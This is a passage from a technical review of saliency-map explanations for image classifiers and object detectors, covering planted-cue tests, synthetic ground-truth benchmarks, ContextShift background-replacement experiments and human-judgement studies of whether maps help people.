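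The third row represents an examiner who has no images with the tag. High similarity would mean that the faulty model's maps look normal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the examiner can't tell from the maps that the model is faulty, but only guided backpropagation has a high score here. By their rule of thumb, scores from 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the other maps did differ from the normal model's. This difference may have nothing to do with the tag, since two normal models trained separately could also produce different maps, and the study doesn't report a score for such a pair. An examiner usually has only one model and nothing to compare it with.

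They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. With SmoothGrad maps, the median answer was 4 for the normal model and 3 for the faulty one, whether or not the participants had been warned about possible cues. With no explanation, the median for the faulty model was 4. The maps may have made people somewhat more cautious about the faulty model, but didn't lead them to reject it.

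Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the SSIM scores are hard to interpret. In their simple test, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map. They propose training a second classifier to predict from a saliency map whether the model it explains relies on a planted cue. For each cue, they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that did not, and kept 30 of each for testing.

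On images of simple shapes, the second classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 84% to 90% even on images without the cue, if they came from the class that had carried the cue in training. The maps therefore contain information about the cue that people often can't see. But the classifier learned to recognise each cue from the maps of 140 models whose status was already known, and someone examining a single detector for an unknown cue has no comparable set of maps to learn from.

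### Evidence spread over several objects

A model may also combine cues in ways that a map can't show clearly. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested this with small black images that contain up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. They chose the labels so that a classifier had to learn one of seven rules, then checked the rule on new images with every combination of objects. Two of the rules depend on a single object, such as "answer 1 if the large box is present". The other five are more complex. For example, one gives the answer 1 only if both boxes are present, and another uses the large box if the small box is present and the letter if it isn't.

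Kim and colleagues measured the share of each map's saliency that fell on the objects relevant to the rule. This is the energy score computed on the model's actual evidence instead of an annotated object. For the simple rules, most methods put more than half of their saliency on the right object on average, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. Every method scored lower on the complex rules, and only one method on one rule succeeded for all combinations of objects. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so a viewer couldn't tell which rule the model was using.

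For some images, the right map is debatable. If the small box is present and the large one is missing, the second complex rule gives the answer 0 because of the missing box, which has no pixels for a map to highlight. Kim and colleagues count the small box as the relevant object.

They also replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, which lowered the scores further. Every method then scored far below one half on the combinations of objects where it did worst, even for the simple rules. These models were classifiers, but COCO's scenes are at least as cluttered as a stadium, and Yamauchi and colleagues' detector also needed two things at once. A method that succeeds with a single dot on COCO may therefore fail with a more complicated cue.

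### What produced the label and what the model uses

Experimenters control the whole image in a synthetic dataset, but they still have to find out what the model learned. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates two meanings of the "ground truth" of an explanation. The first is the features that determined the label when the data was created. The second is the features that affect the model's prediction. A faithful map should show the features that affect the prediction, even if the model has learned the wrong thing.

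In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) place filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class has the same range of backgrounds, so the background doesn't indicate the class. Classifiers trained on these images reach about 99% accuracy on new ones, and the researchers infer that the classifiers use the shape.

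That is a reasonable inference, but it doesn't show that the classifiers use every pixel of the shape. One corner may be enough to distinguish a triangle from a circle, so a map that highlights only that corner could be faithful and still match the full shape poorly.

Domeniconi and colleagues use the dataset mainly to check whether evaluation scores favour maps that match the shape. A common score called Average Drop did worst. It multiplies the image by the map and measures how far the model's confidence falls. On ImageNet photographs, a meaningless map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels got about as good an Average Drop score as maps from real methods.

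Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure the model's evidence directly. They use silhouettes of artificial birds made of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. To find the importance of a part, they remove it and record the change in the model's output:

importance of part j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

Here f is the model's score for the class and x is the image. If the score is 0.9 for the whole bird, 0.3 without the beak and 0.8 without the tail, the beak has an importance of 0.6 and the tail 0.1. The original bird dataset, FunnyBirds, includes training images with parts missing, so removing a part doesn't produce an unfamiliar image. This avoids a major problem with deleting pixels from COCO photographs.

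They compared six saliency methods with these values, using a similarity score on which a perfect map gets 1. The averages ranged from 0.293 for LIME to 0.380 for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, but the results varied so much between images that the ranking means little. On another score, which measures how well a map separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, LIME came first with 0.932, while integrated gradients scored 0.510, about the same as a random map.

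Removing one part at a time can still give the wrong answer. If either the beak or the tail is enough on its own to identify the bird, removing only one changes nothing, and both get an importance of zero. A map that highlights them would then score badly even though the model relies on at least one of them. Testing parts in combination would reveal this, but even six parts give 64 combinations per image.

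## Experiments that change the background

Objects in COCO usually appear in their normal surroundings. Most photographs of skis, for example, also show snow and a skier. If a saliency map for the skis highlights the snow, the detector may depend on the snow to find the skis, or it may respond to the snow but still find the skis without it. The map can't show how the detector would respond to skis on a carpet. Masking methods such as D-RISE hide the snow, but they leave a blank patch in its place. To test the detector in a different setting, an experimenter has to keep the skis, replace the snow, and run the detector again.

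### Early experiments

In 2018, two teams edited COCO photographs to see how detectors reacted to other objects in the scene. Nemes and Jordan (2018), in *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories*, took each of COCO's 80 classes in turn, painted its objects grey in 5,000 validation images, and measured average precision (AP) for every class. When they painted out the people, Faster R-CNN's AP for snowboards fell to 35% of its normal value. Painting out people lowered the AP for skis slightly more (to 71%) than painting out the skis themselves (to 76%). The grey paint kept each object's outline, which may be why the detector could still find skis with no visible detail. By contrast, painting out any other class changed Faster R-CNN's AP for bears and zebras by about 1% at most.

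*The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) describes experiments that pasted objects into scenes where they didn't belong. In a living room, the detector missed a pasted elephant at some positions and called it a chair at another. The elephant also made a cup and a book disappear from the detections. Across 29 images, a pasted object clearly changed the other detections at about 21% of the positions tested, and at 4.5% of those where it covered none of the original objects. Rosenfeld and colleagues warn that pasting creates abrupt edges unlike those in the training images, so the edges may have caused some of these errors.

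### How ContextShift works

Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, ran a much larger and more controlled set of experiments. They started with the 4,952 images in COCO's 2017 validation set that have annotated objects, and tested five detectors: Faster R-CNN, YOLO26M, Deformable DETR, and two newer transformer detectors, RF-DETR and D-FINE. They made three kinds of change:

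- They moved, shrank, enlarged or rotated one object within its own photograph, and used an inpainting program to fill the hole.
- They kept all the annotated objects and replaced everything else with a solid colour, a smooth gradient or blurry noise.
- They placed objects on natural backgrounds from Places365, a collection of about 1.8 million photographs sorted into 365 types of scene. They used only backgrounds with no detectable objects, so that new detections could be traced to the original objects.

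To measure how well an object suits a type of scene, they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). It compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI(o, p) = log₂[P(o, p) / (P(o) × P(p))] / −log₂ P(o, p)

P(o) is the share of images that contain object o, P(p) is the share that show scene type p, and P(o, p) is the share with both. Suppose 10% of images contain a boat, 5% show a harbour, and 2% show both. By chance, 0.5% would show both, so the pairing is four times as common as expected. The top of the formula is log₂ 4 = 2 and the bottom is −log₂ 0.02 ≈ 5.64, so the NPMI is about 0.35.

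The scale runs from −1, for things that never occur together, to 1, for things that always do, and 0 means they are unrelated. Pizza scored 0.87 with pizzerias and −0.18 with zen gardens.

### More missed objects, fewer false positives

The table shows the change in the number of missed objects and false positives relative to the original photographs. Each figure is an average over the five detectors, and the figures for missed objects also give the range in brackets.

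| Change to the image | Missed objects | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Object moved | +16% (0% to +41%) | −20% |
| Object enlarged | −9% (−12% to −5%) | +5% |
| Object shrunk | +106% (+41% to +168%) | −18% |
| Object rotated | +94% (+62% to +147%) | +6% |
| Solid-colour background | +13% (−3% to +43%) | −41% |
| Smooth-gradient background | +20% (+6% to +51%) | −37% |
| Noise background | +32% (+11% to +67%) | −52% |
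| Natural background, single-object images | +162% (+90% to +227%) | −47% |
| Natural background, all images | +46% (+24% to +72%) | −19% |

The paper's summary table gives the change in missed objects for moving as −16.4%, but its figures for the individual detectors average +16.4%.

Shrinking and rotating the object harmed detection a lot, but they also change the object's appearance. A shrunken dog has fewer pixels, and an upside-down one looks unlike most dogs in the training data. Moving the object is a cleaner test of context, and it did much less harm.

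The largest increases come from 1,079 images that each have a single annotated object, from one of 30 classes with clear links to types of scene. Faster R-CNN missed 227% more objects on natural backgrounds, and Deformable DETR missed 90% more. The last row covers one randomly chosen object from each of the 4,952 images.

These percentages depend on how many objects the detector missed to begin with. Suppose a detector misses 10% of lone objects and 30% of objects in busier scenes. An increase of 227% would raise the first figure to 33%, and an increase of 72% would raise the second to 52%. Both rises are about 22 percentage points.

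False positives drop partly because of the experiment's design, since the new backgrounds contain little for a detector to find. COCO's missing annotations may also contribute, because replacing the background removes unlabeled objects, and detections of those objects had counted as false positives.

### What average precision can hide

On the single-object images, YOLO26M missed 159% more objects with natural backgrounds, yet its AP was 93% of normal on average. Both figures can be right. If a detector misses 4 objects in 100 on the original images and 10 in 100 on the new ones, its misses rise by 150%, but the share of objects it finds falls only from 96% to 90%.

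A drop in false positives can also offset the extra misses. Suppose a detector finds 8 of 10 dogs, with 4 false boxes spread evenly among the correct ones. Its precision is about 0.67 up to a recall of 0.8, so its AP is about 0.53. If it then finds only 7 dogs but returns no false boxes, its AP rises to 0.70.

Two detectors can also lose the same share of their AP but differ in how much their misses increase. In the test on all images, Deformable DETR and RF-DETR both kept 75% of their AP on natural backgrounds, but misses rose by 27% for Deformable DETR and 51% for RF-DETR.

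Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, had already shown that COCO scores say little about performance on unusual images. They collected 6,782 images of COCO's classes in six forms: sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos, handmade objects and bad weather. A standard Faster R-CNN fell from an mAP of 37.4 on COCO to 16.4 on COCO-O. Because better detectors tend to do better on both datasets, Mao and colleagues also calculate "effective robustness", which is how far a detector exceeds the COCO-O score that its COCO score would predict:

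effective robustness = mAP on COCO-O − 0.45 × mAP on COCO

DETR scored 42.0 on COCO and 17.1 on COCO-O, so its effective robustness is about −1.8. Faster R-CNN has a lower COCO score but a higher effective robustness, −0.4.

COCO-O can't show how much of a detector's loss in mAP is due to context, because its images, such as a tattoo of a dog, change both the object and its surroundings. The five detectors in ContextShift all lose about half of their mAP on COCO-O, even though the increase in objects they missed on natural backgrounds ranged from 24% to 72%.

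### Why middling backgrounds worked best

Detection was best when the object and scene were moderately compatible, with an NPMI near zero, and got worse towards both extremes. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that unlikely scenes give the detector no supporting evidence, while in very typical scenes a pasted object falls outside the narrow range of lighting, scale or position that the detector associates with the scene.

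The choice of backgrounds may also help explain the drop at the typical end. A kitchen with no detectable objects is unusual, so the scenes with the highest scores may have lacked the things that usually make such scenes useful as context.

To check whether pasting caused the pattern, the team sorted 36,335 objects in unaltered COCO photographs into fifths by their compatibility with the scene. Detectors again did best on the middle fifth, though the pattern was weaker. Compared with that fifth, misses were 29% to 66% more common in the least compatible fifth and 8% to 23% more common in the most compatible one. This makes it less likely that pasting produced the whole pattern. But each fifth contains different objects, and the least compatible one may have more small objects or difficult classes.

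### Objects with no candidate box

A detector might miss an object because its confidence fell just below the threshold, which was 0.25 in these tests. Zlotnikov and colleagues therefore also counted candidates, which are output boxes with a confidence of at least 0.01 and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object. Compared with the original photographs, the number of objects with a candidate fell by 22.5% in the least compatible fifth of natural backgrounds, 3.6% in the middle fifth and 9.9% in the most compatible fifth. In the least compatible fifth, average confidence fell by only 3.3%. The team concludes that changing the context mainly stops candidates from forming.

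The way they measured confidence exaggerates this contrast. They averaged it only over objects that had a candidate both before and after the change. If the confidence of a well-placed box falls from 0.30 to 0.005, the object counts as having no candidate, so the average excludes the drop.

Even when a detector outputs no candidate for an object, the network may also have had a well-placed box for it internally. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, examined the internal boxes of two detectors on ordinary COCO images. Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, missed 32.7%. In about 58% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 78% of RetinaNet's, the detector had a well-placed box but classified it as background. Another 20% of Faster R-CNN's misses had no suitable region proposal. Separating these two kinds of miss would be useful for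 ContextShift, because a saliency map can explain the low score of a box that exists inside the network.

### The objects that saliency studies leave out

Saliency studies usually start from a detector's output, so they leave out objects that the detector missed completely. This is true of the randomisation tests by Padmanabhan and colleagues, and even of the main test by Petsiuk and colleagues, which included incorrect detections. These samples therefore exclude the objects for which context did the most harm to detection.

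Averaging saliency over only the objects that a detector still finds after the backgrounds change can make it look less dependent on context than it is. Suppose a detector finds 90 objects in their usual surroundings. For 60 of them, it relies mostly on the object, and 10% of the saliency in a faithful map falls on the context. For the other 30, 50% does. The average over all 90 is about 23%. If the detector misses those 30 objects when the backgrounds change, the average for the remaining detections is 10%, even though the detector is the same.

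Several methods could produce maps for the missing objects:

- D-RISE can do this, as it did for the missed backpack. A researcher could use the same object as the target before and after changing the background, and compare the two maps.
- Gradient methods can start from a box that the detector rejected. In DExT, Padmanabhan and colleagues did this for a missed motorcycle with a class score of 0.13, well below the threshold of 0.5. The map highlighted the fuel tank and the right throttle, so the detector had responded to relevant parts but not strongly enough.
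- *BSED* (2023) uses Shapley values to make maps with negative as well as positive values. They can help show whether an object lacked supporting evidence overall or whether a particular region counted against it.

Suppose a detector finds a pair of skis on snow but misses them when the background is changed to carpet. A saliency map with negative values might show that the carpet's pattern lowered the score, but it could not highlight the snow, which is no longer in the image. To find out whether the snow had mattered, the researcher would also need the map for the original photograph.

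### How far the results depend on the method

Pasted images look artificial, so Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the single-object test with five levels of blending. The simplest was plain copying and pasting, and the others progressively trimmed the object's edge, softened it, matched the object's brightness to the background and blurred it slightly. The size of the effect varied, but misses still increased and compatibility mattered in much the same way. A more direct control would be to cut out each object and paste it back into its own photograph. Only 3.6% of objects in the middle fifth lost their candidates, which gives a rough idea of what that control would show. Pasting alone therefore probably explains little of the 22.5% loss in the least compatible fifth.

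The compatibility scores come from another detector, YOLO-World, which the team ran on the Places365 images. Scores computed from each of the five tested detectors correlated with these at 0.68 to 0.78. But all of these scores could share a bias. If detectors find boats more easily in harbours than in car parks, the scores will overstate how strongly boats and harbours go together.

The headline increase also depends heavily on how the team measured compatibility. With NPMI, Faster R-CNN missed 227% more objects. With a measure based on how often the object and scene appear together in COCO captions, the increase was only 19%, and three of the other detectors missed fewer objects than on the original photographs. A deliberately meaningless measure, based on the spelling of the names, gave an increase of 126% for Faster R-CNN. The NPMI average weights equal stretches of the scale equally,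 so rare, extreme pairings count heavily. The 227% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the increase on a typical new background.

All the objects came from COCO's validation set, so the results may not carry over to other classes or to images from other sources.

### Other recent work on context

Changing the background in driving scenes causes a similar loss. Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025), in *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, placed road users and vehicles from the Cityscapes dataset on random natural backgrounds. A standard detector's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell from 65.4 to 43.1. A version that processed objects and background separately fell from 73.6 to 59.8, but it needed the true outline of every object even at test time, which a detector in use would not have.

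Training on varied backgrounds is more practical. In *Consistency Beyond Contrast*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained text-prompted detectors on images of the same objects in different settings, which made the detectors less sensitive to replaced backgrounds. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26M on COCO's training set plus about 11,000 altered images. On 990 unaltered test images, it missed 9% to 22% fewer objects than a version retrained on COCO alone, depending on how the added images had been altered.

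They also report that training with swapped backgrounds improved results on the other kinds of change by 11.3 percentage points. That comparison is unfair, because the baseline's average includes the swapped-background test, which was by far the hardest. When both averages cover the same four tests, the gain is less than one percentage point.

Reducing a detector's use of context isn't always desirable. In *Don't let the information slip away*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a detector designed to use more background information and report that it outperforms other detectors on COCO. COCO's test images have the same kinds of surroundings as its training images, so using the background can raise a detector's score. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue that context can be essential when the object is unclear. They cite an ImageNet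 experiment in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly classified nearly 75% of the images that an object-only classifier got wrong.

Researchers can also keep the scene and change the object. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add strange objects to street photographs. Given the prompt "object", Grounding DINO missed 16% of the added objects, compared with 14% of the real objects in the original photographs. An object's position affected detection more than its type did.

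Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, made 97,722 COCO images in which a generated object replaces an original one, often in an unsuitable place. They kept an image only if YOLOv8x detected the new object. In a check of 1,000 images against human judgements, YOLOv8x recognised only 68% of the objects that people considered successfully generated. The dataset is unsuitable for measuring how often strange surroundings make detectors miss objects, because the filter removed many of those cases.

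*Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison of maps and interventions. It reports that the pixels sufficient for a COCO detection often extend beyond its box, and that changing only the pixels outside the box sometimes removes the detection. ContextShift has the altered images for a broader comparison but includes no saliency maps. A researcher could make a map for each object in its original photograph, measure how much saliency falls on the background, and then replace the background. If the maps are faithful, the detector should most often lose the objects that had the most saliency on their background.

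## What studies with human judges measure

Saliency maps are meant for people to read, and several teams have tested maps for detectors with human participants. Some studies record which map people prefer, some compare the map with where people look, and others give people a task and count correct answers. Preference and agreement with human gaze measure plausibility, because the participants don't know which pixels the detector used. Counting correct answers can show whether a map helps people do the task.

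### Which maps people prefer

Petsiuk and colleagues asked 32 online workers to compare D-RISE maps from a stronger detector, YOLOv3 (55.3 mAP on COCO), and a smaller, weaker one, YOLOv3-Tiny (33.1 mAP). The study used 242 objects that both had detected correctly. For each object, workers saw one map from each detector, labelled "Robot 1" and "Robot 2" at random, and rated on a five-point scale which explanation was better. Each object received five answers.

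Participants preferred the maps from the stronger detector, YOLOv3, in 50.2% of cases and those from the weaker detector in 27.4%. The paper calls these shares of users, but 27.4% of 32 people would be 8.8 people, so they must be shares of answers. In the other 22.4%, participants presumably saw no difference. Among answers that expressed a preference, about 65% favoured YOLOv3.

The study assumes that a better detector should have more reasonable-looking maps. The result suggests that D-RISE maps vary with the detector in a way that people notice, but there is more than one possible reason. YOLOv3-Tiny may rely more on context, which its maps may show faithfully. It may also lose more detections when D-RISE hides half of the image, which would make its maps noisier.

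Zhao and Chan ran a similar comparison with ODAM maps for two versions of the detector FCOS, which had mAPs of 36.6 and 42.3. Judges favored the better version's maps in 38.2% of answers and the other version's in 28.6%.

In the ODAM paper's main preference study, 40 people ranked maps from four methods for 120 correctly detected COCO objects, according to which gave the most reasonable insight into how the detector had found the object. ODAM came first in 53.8% of the 1,200 rankings, D-RISE in 35.1%, Grad-CAM++ in 7.3% and Grad-CAM in 3.9%. People had good reason to reject Grad-CAM's maps, which don't single out one object. The preference for ODAM over D-RISE is harder to interpret, because D-RISE maps have speckled backgrounds and people may have preferred ODAM's maps because they look cleaner.

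### Preferences and numerical scores in DExT

For DExT, Padmanabhan and colleagues recruited 52 people, including researchers, students, engineers and office secretaries. Each compared seven pairs of saliency maps for images from COCO's 2017 test set. Both maps in a pair explained the same output of the same detector, so participants compared saliency methods, not detectors. The team converted the answers into Elo ratings, a chess rating system in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser.

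The team also ranked the methods by deletion and insertion scores:

| Detector | People's favourite | Best method by deletion and insertion | Numerical rank of people's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 2nd of 4 |
| SSD512 | Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad | Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad | 1st of 4 |
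| Faster R-CNN | Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | Guided backpropagation | 3rd of 4 |

The paper describes the two rankings as consistent, but they have the same top method for only one detector. The numerical ranking for Faster R-CNN also seems to contain an error. The paper orders methods by adding up their ranks, which should have put guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad first, with 13 points against 15 for the version without SmoothGrad. The method people liked best would still be third after this correction.

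The human ranking is also based on little data. The 364 comparisons cover three detectors and six pairs of methods, or about 20 for each pair on each detector. On Faster R-CNN, people may simply have disliked guided backpropagation's checkerboard pattern, which also appears when the detector's weights are random.

The team compared the detectors with eight versions of the deletion and insertion tests. Some versions tracked the class probability and others the box's IoU, either for one candidate box or for the detector's final output. SSD ranked best overall with every saliency method, and the team writes in the paper's abstract that SSD is explained most faithfully. But SSD came last with every method when the team deleted pixels and tracked the IoU of a single candidate box. The team writes in the conclusion that no detector clearly has better explanations.

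When the researchers inspected the maps by eye, they favoured EfficientDet because its maps had no obvious artefacts, but it never ranked best overall on the numerical tests. Both findings can be right, because a clean map is easier to read but its top pixels need not have the largest effect on the detection. Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the better explanation is subjective and may not match the pixels' true importance.

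People's preferences are better evidence of whether they can read a display. In a second task, the same participants voted on four ways to summarise the maps for all the detections in one image. Drawing a polygon around each important region received 89 of the 156 votes. "None of the methods" received 18, mostly for images with more than nine detections or several overlapping ones.

### Why judges may reward an outline

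A judge who sees a photograph of a dog and some saliency maps can most easily check whether each map highlights the dog, and the pointing and energy scores measure the same thing.

The choice of images makes this more likely, because Petsiuk and colleagues, like Zhao and Chan, used only correct detections of everyday COCO objects, where the object itself seems enough to explain the detection. A false detection would give judges a reason to look elsewhere in the image. If a detector reports a hydrant where there is none, a map that highlights a nearby blue dot is more informative than one that fills the empty box.

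Instructions can have the same effect. The DExT instructions showed a map for a bowl, with most of the important pixels on the bowl. They also showed a map for a person, with a note that it was "highly noisy" and highlighted pixels outside the person. Someone who had just read this might well mark down a map that highlighted ski poles. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which did not study detectors, told its 43 participants to choose maps that highlighted the relevant pixels without being too broad.

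A simple control would be a map that fills COCO's outline of the object with one colour. If people preferred it to the real maps, their preferences would mainly reflect how neatly a map covers the object. None of the three detector studies included such a map.

### Comparing maps with eye movements

Eye tracking records where people look instead of asking for their opinion. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, tracked people's eyes as they searched for cars, trucks and buses in driving scenes. One group of 49 people viewed 160 images, and another group of 27 viewed a different 160. The researchers combined each image's fixations into a smooth attention map. They compared this map with saliency maps for YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN, after adding together the saliency maps for all the objects detected in the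 image.

One of the methods, FullGrad-CAM++, keeps a separate gradient for each cell of a feature map, as ODAM does. Its maps had an average correlation with human attention of about 0.36 for YOLOv5s and 0.54 for Faster R-CNN. Grad-CAM's maps for Faster R-CNN had a correlation of only about 0.05 on images with partly hidden vehicles and 0.11 on the rest.

The team then ran deletion and insertion tests on the human attention maps, as if they were saliency maps. In most cases, the human maps had better insertion scores than the saliency methods, although the participants knew nothing about the detectors. The human maps also had better deletion scores for YOLOv5s, but not for Faster R-CNN. Liu and colleagues suggest that people and detectors may use similar information, which existing saliency methods fail to capture.

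A simpler explanation is that the human maps were smooth and centred on vehicles, so the insertion test restored connected pieces of a car instead of scattered dots. The team's follow-up work supports this. Its method, HAG-XAI, adjusts gradient maps to resemble human attention by smoothing them, reweighting positive and negative values, and balancing large and small objects. For YOLOv5s, the full method raised the insertion score from 0.010 to 0.084, but smoothing alone raised it to 0.081. For Faster R-CNN, smoothing alone scored 0.132, slightly higher than the full method's 0.129.

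Liu and colleagues also checked whether the maps that best matched human attention were the most faithful. Across individual images, the correlation between this match and the insertion score was 0.18 for YOLOv5s and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN, so the match accounts for about 3% and 1% of the variation in insertion scores. The correlations with deletion scores were close to zero. A map's resemblance to human attention is therefore a poor predictor of its scores on these tests.

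Similarity to human attention and insertion score can rank methods in opposite orders. On images with partly hidden vehicles, FullGrad-CAM++ matched human attention better than Grad-CAM++ for YOLOv5s (0.349 against 0.242) but had a lower insertion score (0.011 against 0.025). When the team tested a detector trained on COCO, Grad-CAM++ again had the higher insertion score of the two (0.103 against 0.004). HAG-XAI scored highest, at 0.133, although the team had tuned it on driving scenes.

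For image classifiers, by contrast, Grad-CAM maps scored higher on faithfulness than human attention maps, and making the Grad-CAM maps more human-like usually made them slightly less faithful.

### Finding the right person in a crowd

Zhao and Chan also set a task with a right answer. They showed people saliency maps for detections in crowded photographs from CrowdHuman and asked them to draw a box around the person the detector had found. For each method, ten people answered 15 questions each and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A separate grader, who didn't know which method had produced each map, checked whether the boxes were correct.

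| Method | Correct person | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 14.2% | 1.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 18.8% | 1.5 |
| D-RISE | 60.7% | 2.4 |
| ODAM | 94.0% | 4.6 |

This is stronger evidence than a preference, because participants have to pick the right person whether or not they like the map. It shows that people can tell which detection an ODAM map explains, which may not show up in an automatic score. On CrowdHuman, participants nearly always chose correctly, even though 57% of the ODAM saliency inside people's boxes was in the boxes of people other than the target. Many of those boxes overlap, so the saliency may still have been on the right person.

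But the detector's box already shows which person it found, so a map that only highlighted that box would probably score close to 100% on this task.

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) set a similar task, though its maps were not for detectors. It asked 200 people which class the model was focusing on, based on maps for PASCAL VOC and COCO images with at least two objects. Here too, a map could succeed just by outlining the right object.

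### Whether maps help people predict errors

Human studies are useful because an explanation has to help its reader understand the detector. A map with an excellent deletion score may still leave a safety engineer with the wrong idea of when the detector will fail. Researchers can test for this by asking people to predict what the detector will do and checking their answers.

Most of the evidence on whether saliency maps help people do a task concerns classifiers. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies that measured people's performance with saliency maps, 47 of which included a comparison without them. Maps improved performance in 26 studies, made no difference in 33 and made it worse in 14. These counts add up to more than 47 because some studies found different effects under different conditions.

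Müller also found that people often like maps that don't improve their performance, and that automated scores are a poor guide to usefulness. In tasks about the model, such as predicting its output, maps usually helped only when the model was wrong. Preference studies that include only correct detections therefore leave out the cases where a map is most likely to help.

A good study also needs to separate the effect of the information in a map from the effect of having something extra to look at. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) did this with 1,150 online participants, who studied examples of a classifier's decisions and then predicted its output on new images. While studying the examples, some saw real explanations, some saw none, and some saw maps of visually striking regions that had nothing to do with the classifier. Participants who saw the irrelevant maps made worse predictions than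 those who saw no maps.

In *Seeing through the Eyes of AI*, Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues (2026) displayed saliency maps through an augmented-reality headset, so that the highlights appeared on the objects themselves. In the main study, 16 people with AI experience investigated a detector that sometimes failed to recognise cans of beans or salt, using both the headset and maps on flat, pre-recorded images. Thirteen preferred the headset, although it demanded more effort. Their trust in the system did not differ significantly between the two displays.

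Participants also formed theories about the detector's errors. One thought that it responded to round objects when detecting salt, and another that it confused dog food with beans because the labels were similar. Stanescu and colleagues measured preference, workload, usability and trust, but not whether these theories were right. Both displays included saliency maps, so comparing them can't show whether the maps helped.

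The same setup could test this directly. After exploring the shelf, participants could predict which new cans the detector would mistake for beans, and the experimenters could then test the detector on those cans. One group would see real maps, another would see plain outlines of the objects, and a third would see no maps. Suppose the groups predicted 60%, 59% and 50% of the errors, in that order. The real maps would seem helpful compared with no maps, but plain outlines would give nearly all of the same gain.

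Even a clear advantage over outlines would not prove that the maps were faithful. In Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary example, false explanations help users by looking strange whenever the model is wrong. Researchers would still need to change the cans, for example by covering the labels, to check whether the detector depends on what the maps highlight.
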